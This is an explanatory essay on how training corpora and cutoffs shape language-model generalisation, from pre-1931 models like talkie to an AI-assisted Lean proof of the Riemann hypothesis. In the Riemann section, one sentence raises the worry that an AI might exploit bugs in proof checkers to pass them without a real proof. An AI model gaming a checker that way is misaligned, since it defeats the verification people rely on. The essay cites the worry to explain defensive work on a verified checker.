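A cutoff date is a simpler boundary than a filter for text about AI or medicine, which depends on a classifier's judgement of every document. If a corpus ends in 1930 and every document is correctly dated, everything later is new to a model trained on it, including digital computers, the Second World War and the Python programming language. Asking an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1930 works less well, because the prompt does not reliably remove later knowledge (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*).

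To measure the effect of the cutoff, researchers can train a second model with the same architecture on modern text and compare the two. But old and modern text also differ in subject matter, writing style and the number of copying errors, and any of these could cause a difference between the models.

### talkie and its modern twin

The largest experiment of this kind is talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the date because United States copyright had expired on everything older. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a corpus of web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

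The two models performed similarly on core tests of language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing the questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that transcription errors and differences in subject matter explain why it still did worse on some tests.

Nothing was published digitally in 1930, so software has to turn scanned pages into text, and its transcription errors are a serious problem. In controlled experiments with equal computation, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the raw output of conventional scanning software achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. These figures are averages over 63 tests and can't be converted directly into a share of the gap between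 talkie and its twin, but they show that the twin had a large advantage unrelated to the dates of its training text. Newer transcription software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts into old pages, so using it can undermine the cutoff.

### Old questions in old prose

Writing style is another possible cause of low scores, and one experiment separates it from subject matter. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. They tested it and several other models on HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible continuation of a short description, usually of an everyday activity.

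They first removed questions that required knowledge from after 1800, leaving topics such as cooking and fishing. A modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then rewrote 2,048 of the remaining questions in the prose of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

| Model | Training text | All questions | Older topics only | Rewritten in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
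| GPT-2 XL | Modern | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Modern | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |

Removing modern topics made little difference, but changing the style lowered the scores of both modern models and raised those of the historical ones, though the rise for talkie was not statistically significant. Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie shrank from 15 points to less than 2. The last two columns cover different numbers of questions, but the significance tests compared the same 2,048 questions before and after rewriting. Claude's rewriting may have made some questions easier or harder, but that would tend to move all the scores in the same direction.

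There is fairly good evidence that a corpus, whether historical or modern, limits transfer from one style of writing to another. A historical model's low score on a standard test can therefore reflect unfamiliar prose more than weak reasoning. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern on questions about English-language life between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to the right answers, but could not compete with commercial models when they had to write answers.

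### Writing Python from examples

Python first appeared about 60 years after talkie's cutoff, which makes it a good example of an unseen domain. Levine and colleagues tested pairs of historical and modern models of increasing size on HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which a model completes a function and a program checks whether it works. The prompt included randomly chosen Python functions as examples so that the historical models could learn the notation.

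Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and the measure was the share of problems it solved at least once. This is a generous measure. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Even so, the historical models did far worse than the modern ones. They improved slowly but steadily with scale. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to programs in the prompt.

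As in the studies that removed a whole domain, the gap between the two kinds of model mostly measures the value of the missing text, in this case code. The result relevant to transfer is that the historical models solved any problems at all. Testing whether a modern corpus makes a model better at learning unfamiliar notation would require a programming language new to both models and, ideally, a third model trained on modern text without code.

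### The cipher

The most interesting of their solutions involves a cipher that replaces each letter with the one five places later in the alphabet. The problem supplied a working function for encoding a message and asked for one that decodes it. If a is 0 and z is 25, the two functions have to calculate:

encoded position = (position + 5) mod 26

decoded position = (position − 5) mod 26

Here "mod 26" means wrapping around at the end of the alphabet. Counting from a = 0, the letter w is at position 22. Adding 5 gives 27, which wraps around to 1, so w becomes b. To decode b, the function subtracts 5 from 1, giving −4, which wraps around to 22, the position of w. talkie produced a complete and correct solution by repeating the encoding line and changing only the plus sign to a minus sign.

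Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The model had to connect the request to decode with the right change to a line of code, in a notation it had met only in the prompt. But the idea was already familiar to it, since people wrote about ciphers long before 1931 and any arithmetic book explains that subtraction undoes addition. The prompt also supplied the rest of the program. The result is therefore closer to combining a familiar idea with unfamiliar notation than to learning a new domain from nothing.

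Talkie may have made the successful edit by chance, since a model that tends to copy code with small variations will sometimes swap a plus for a minus in 100 attempts. Researchers could test this by counting how often talkie makes other one-character changes, or by using a cipher whose inverse needs more than a change of sign. For example, if the encoder multiplies each letter's position by 3, wrapping around as before, the decoder has to multiply by 9. Solving several such problems would be much stronger evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation than one successful edit.

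Larger models would show whether the slow improvement continues. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3 that summer, and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. In September, Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest historical models. Most of the others are much smaller. Ranke-4B, for example, is a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). That paper presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese.

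### Checking whether the cutoff held

Text from after the cutoff can get into the corpus when a document has the wrong date or contains a modern introduction or an editor's footnote. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. The output of an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie clearly reflected Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

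One way to look for such leaks is to measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of dated events:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) ÷ length of the description in bytes

Levine and colleagues measured how surprising descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature were to a model, in bits per byte of text. For example, a 100-byte description to which the model gives a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ has a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

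A model's surprise might rise after its cutoff because later events are harder to describe in predictable words, and *Lüshi-1840* stresses that such a rise needs comparison with a control model. Luo and colleagues made that comparison with 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. TypewriterLM's average surprise was 1.24 bits per byte before its cutoff and 1.60 after it, while that of a modern Llama model stayed roughly flat. The historical models had therefore not learned most of what happened later. But an average over hundreds of events would hardly change if a few modern documents had leaked into the training data.

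Surprise also began to rise shortly before the cutoffs, so there is no sharp break at the cutoffs themselves. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with tests that compare a model's forecasts before and after its cutoff. The model's training text legitimately contains more information about events near the cutoff than about distant ones, and this difference can look like leakage.

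Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about the events directly. They kept 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could date and describe correctly, and used the same model to mark the answers. A strict pass required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question, while a relaxed pass did not require the year. The table shows results for versions trained to answer questions.

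| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The rates after the cutoff are very low, but they are weaker evidence that the training data contained no later text for TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 than for talkie. A model that fully answers questions about only 6% of the events in its own period could have been trained on text about many later events and still fail to recall them. Some of the relaxed passes may also be lucky guesses.

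Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to their source. TypewriterLM correctly dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, and an earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both facts appear in long-running serials, a series on mineral resources that began in 1882 and the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The library's records gave the year each series began, so volumes from long after 1913 passed the date filter. Outsiders can't easily look for similar errors in talkie's corpus, since the developers did not release it with the model. In *Introducing talkie*, a blog post about the release, Willison (2026) hoped that they would release the corpus later.

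Leaked text from after the cutoff affects some tests more than others. A few pages about Roosevelt are very unlikely to help a model write Python, but they could easily lead it to a correct "prediction" about the 1930s.

### Post-training with modern models

Modern influence can also enter after pretraining. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and trained it further on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour in anachronistic ways. After this process, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in the numbered-list style of web articles. Comparing the base version of talkie with its modern twin, which is also a base model, avoids this problem because neither had this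 training.

Luo and colleagues limited the influence of modern models on their fine-tuning data by restricting the answers to words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". This restriction reduces the risk of teaching the model modern facts. Modern models still wrote some of the questions and helped choose the examples, and their selection could still favour examples that fit present-day ideas of a good answer.

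### Reaching later scientific ideas

Levine and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Michael Hla has tried something more modest with GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters trained on 22 billion tokens. One version, described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, receives experimental evidence that conflicts with nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect, and has to work out why the old theory fails. After reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well, this version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, and a later version scored higher.

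This is weak evidence of independent discovery. The prompt presents the crucial experiment, so the model doesn't have to identify the problem or select the relevant observations. The rewards can also steer it towards the modern explanation, even if that explanation never appeared in its training text.

The standard GPT-1900 model was also trained on some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, and Hla has since built a version without it. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which describes the model behind the physics versions, lists further training on physics texts from before 1905. Max Planck had explained blackbody radiation in 1900 by assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts, so those texts could contain the answer to one of the test's main puzzles. Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect dates from 1905 and is a better test, provided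 that the training data included no later text and the rewards did not already favour his answer.

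## Tests of deployed models on unfamiliar material

Most deployed models have unpublished training corpora, so unlike with a model trained only on text from before 1931, outside researchers don't know even roughly what the training data left out. They have to infer from a model's behaviour how much it depends on that data. To do this, they change a detail that should make no difference to a task, or they test the model on work published after its training ended.

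### Counting cities and chemicals

The number of items in a list does not depend on what the items are, so a model that has learned to count should count cities and chemicals equally well. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, gave four models lists of cities, chemicals, people's names, addresses, phone numbers or symbols such as emojis, and asked how many items there were. The shortest lists had 7 to 17 items and the longest had 550 to 650. The main measure is:

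semantic gap = accuracy on the best class − accuracy on the worst class

| Model | Gap | Gap when the prompt names the separator | Gap when tags mark each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 points | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

A gap would appear even if a model counted every class equally well, because the formula picks the highest and lowest of six noisy scores. Each class had 20 lists in each of four length ranges, or 80 in total. (Ríos-García and colleagues give the limits of only three ranges, but every gap is a multiple of 1/80.) If the true accuracy were 50% for every class, each score would have a standard error of:

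√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 80) = 5.6 points

By chance alone, the highest and lowest of six such scores would differ by 14 points on average (about 2.5 standard errors), and by less than 23 points 95% of the time. These figures are upper limits, because chance produces smaller gaps when the true accuracy is further from 50%. The gap for o3 is too large to be due to chance, and the gap for Claude probably is too, but the other two may well be due to chance.

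The second and third columns show that the gaps for o3 and Claude don't come from difficulty telling where one item ends and the next begins. The control for length is less convincing. A chemical name averages 41 tokens and a city 3.3, so Ríos-García and colleagues also compared lists with equal numbers of tokens. The gap grew for every model except o3, where it hardly changed. But a list of 1,000 tokens holds roughly 300 cities or 24 chemicals, ignoring the separators, and lists with more items are harder to count. Cities with unusually long names would have made a better control, because each comparison matches either the number of items or the number of tokens and leaves the other very different.

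It is also doubtful that meaning causes the gap, as the paper's title suggests. Shuffling the tokens inside each item destroys most of its meaning. This changed the results, but when the prompt also named the separator, shuffled and intact items gave similar results. Ríos-García and colleagues take this as a sign that the models respond to the distribution of tokens rather than their meaning.

The study does not measure the effect of corpus frequency, because nobody counted how often the items or classes occur in the training data, and the classes also differ in length, spelling and punctuation. Their ranking doesn't fit a simple explanation based on frequency either. The models handled randomly generated phone numbers fairly well, although few of these can have been in any corpus, while simple symbols were surprisingly difficult.

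One part of the study varied the training data, but only in fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned from the same 13-billion-parameter model on 60,000 examples from different datasets ended up with different strengths. For example, accuracy on phone numbers rose from 20% to 30% after one version of this fine-tuning. With so few lists per class, a change of that size could be chance.

### A sum disguised as a sentence

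Familiar words can interfere with a task when they stand for something else. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models a table that assigned a new symbol to each digit and to the plus and equals signs, then a sum written in those symbols. In one case, "what" meant 3, "is" meant 4 and "France" meant plus, so the sum 34825 + 6071 read "what is the capital of France , answer in one word".

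The researchers used five sums and repeated each ten times at every level of disguise. The table gives the share of correct sums.

| What the symbols spelled out | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Random words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a long answer | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
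| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

The top row is good evidence of transfer, because all four models added correctly at least 94% of the time in a new notation. The lower rows show that familiar wording interfered with the same skill. Models seldom answered the question about France instead of doing the sum. More often they recognised the sum but got it wrong, so the words also disrupted the calculation. This resembles role-token bias in artificial languages, where a token's usual role can override the rule in the prompt.

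The model o1 made no errors at the first four levels and few at the last, which is hard to reconcile with De Leeuw and colleagues' conclusion that language models lack genuine reasoning. o1 presumably also trained on a great deal of ordinary text, so if such text made this kind of symbol use impossible to learn, o1 should have failed too.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 have identical scores in four of the five rows. This would be a remarkable coincidence for models from different companies, and may be a copying error. Each sum had only one sentence at each level, so an awkward sentence could account for much of a drop in scores. As in the counting study, nobody measured or changed the training data.

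### Newer models and known facts

Both studies used models from about 2024 and 2025. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with web search turned off. Each of 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini, which had helped write the questions, to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning.

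Separate questions tested whether the models knew the deciding facts. Depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the cases where it made an error. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors. The models could therefore compare two people, and often knew the facts, but did not always use them. Calderon and colleagues found something similar when they separated encoding a fact from recalling it.

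Hu and colleagues propose that frequent associations in the corpus cause these errors. In simplified form, their theory predicts:

P(wrong answer) ÷ P(right answer) ≥ frequency of the misleading association ÷ frequency of the relevant one

The derivation assumes that the details of the prompt do not favour either candidate, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The evidence also counts against the simplest version of the theory, because models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, judging by Wikipedia page views, page length and links. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading associations are more specific, such as one between a person and a prize. They acknowledge that they did not measure how often these associations occur and can't identify their frequency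 as the only cause.

### Papers published after the cutoff

A model's training cutoff roughly separates familiar from unfamiliar material. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into interactive exercises. In each exercise, an AI agent proposes a subtopic, designs a study, receives the paper's actual result and decides what to do next. At the end, the agent states its conclusions, and another model compares them with the paper's. All the models tested except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their cutoffs.

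Cui interprets the drop as a boundary between interpolation, or working within the range of the training data, and extrapolation beyond it. A simpler explanation is that having read a paper helps a model reproduce it. A proposal succeeds in the exercise only if its wording is close enough to a step the original researchers took, so a sensible but different experiment fails and a model that remembers the paper has an advantage. The drop would then reflect the value of having seen the answer, as in the experiments that removed medical text, rather than an inability to do new science.

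The later papers may also be harder, and with only 30 papers a few difficult ones could produce a drop. Comparing models with different training cutoffs could help check this. By Cui's dates, o3's training data ends in June 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in January 2025, so papers published between those dates are new to o3 but possibly familiar to Gemini. If familiarity explains the drop, o3 should lose ground to Gemini on those papers in particular, whereas both should do worse if the papers are harder. This comparison would depend on the stated cutoffs, and Cui notes that developers do not always disclose exact dates or what they add in later training.

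### The claim of a fixed horizon

Some researchers draw a much stronger conclusion, that a language model cannot go beyond its training data at all. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, give this claim a formal definition. By their definition, a model cannot reliably perform a task if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The task needs an output outside the convex hull of the training data. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board.
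2. The task needs causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations do not contain.
3. The task concerns events, theories or data that first became available after the training data ends.

They tested a language model on an electrical experiment, a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They asked the model to write a program that generates measurements from the experiment, first giving it only basic details and then the full procedure, and compared the output with real measurements. Real voltage and current measurements each have their own noise, so they never fit Ohm's law exactly. The average deviation was about 0.006 ohms in the real data but only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data, which is no more than a computer's rounding error. The data generated with the full procedure also stayed entirely below 0.3 volts, where the diodes' characteristic behaviour does not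 appear.

These faults are a good reason not to treat generated numbers as measurements, but they are weak evidence for a general limit. The exact fit suggests that the program calculated one quantity from the others, which a programmer could correct by adding separate noise to each. The model lacked information about one particular circuit, and a person who had never run the experiment couldn't write down its measurements either. The same failure could therefore occur in a system that generalised very well.

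The definition cannot explain why a model fails beyond the horizon, because failing there is part of the definition. The convex hull depends on how one represents text as points, and nobody can calculate it for an unpublished corpus. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a new point from the same source as the training data will usually fall outside the hull, unless the number of training points is astronomically large. Ordinary new sentences, which models routinely handle, could therefore lie beyond the horizon.

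### A proof that no corpus contained

Mathematics provides a cleaner test of the claim because a proof that nobody has found cannot be in any corpus, whereas a corpus search can miss examples that are there. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude.

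He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that the steps are valid. Several independent proof checkers also accepted the proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes one of them, which is itself formally verified. Breitner wrote it because AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, which raised the worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof.

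The definition by Kimuya and colleagues covers this case. It includes mathematical theorems among the laws that a task's output may have to satisfy, and a proof that did not exist when training ended seems to meet the third condition. Claude's contribution to the proof therefore suggests that tasks beyond the horizon are possible.

A defender of the claim could reply that the proof only recombines existing mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. But if combining that work into a proof that had eluded everyone counts as interpolation, then staying within the training distribution hardly limits discovery. So the claim is either false or too weak to rule out any important result in mathematics. The narrower claim that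 no model can know the outcome of an experiment nobody has run still holds.

Another possible reply is that the new ideas came from Alpöge, who worked with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, but he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Since both contributed, the proof isn't evidence of what a model can do alone.

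Other results involved less guidance. Torres also reports that OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. Anthropic describes an earlier result about the zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis. Claude found it during an unsuccessful attempt to settle the hypothesis, building on work by human mathematicians. Models can therefore sometimes produce new results even with little help.

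### Why proofs say little about frequency

The effect of corpus composition cannot be determined from these proofs, because there is no second Claude, trained on a different corpus, to compare with the first. Pretraining is also only one of several causes of the result. Reinforcement learning may teach a model methods that were rare in the pretraining text, tools let it run calculations, and an expert can abandon unpromising directions.

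Search combined with a proof checker can hide even a very large effect of frequency. In an invented example, a model finds a correct proof on 1% of attempts in a well-covered field and on 0.01% in an obscure one. The checker rejects every wrong attempt, so one success is enough. If attempts are independent, as in the earlier calculation for talkie's programming test, the chance of at least one success grows as follows:

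| Attempts | Well-covered field | Obscure field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 99.3% |

The model is 100 times more likely to succeed on a single attempt in the well-covered field, but after 50,000 attempts the chance of at least one success is almost the same in both fields. Someone who saw only the finished proofs would therefore conclude that coverage made no difference, while a user who asks one question and cannot check the answer would face the full 100-fold difference.

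Number theory is also a poor example of an unfamiliar domain. Mathematicians have written about it for centuries, and developers often add extra mathematics to their corpora, as Olmo 3's developers did. The Riemann proof is closer to an unseen combination of well-documented parts than to a subject the corpus barely covers. Talkie's attempts at Python test an unseen domain more directly, and its successes there were far more modest.
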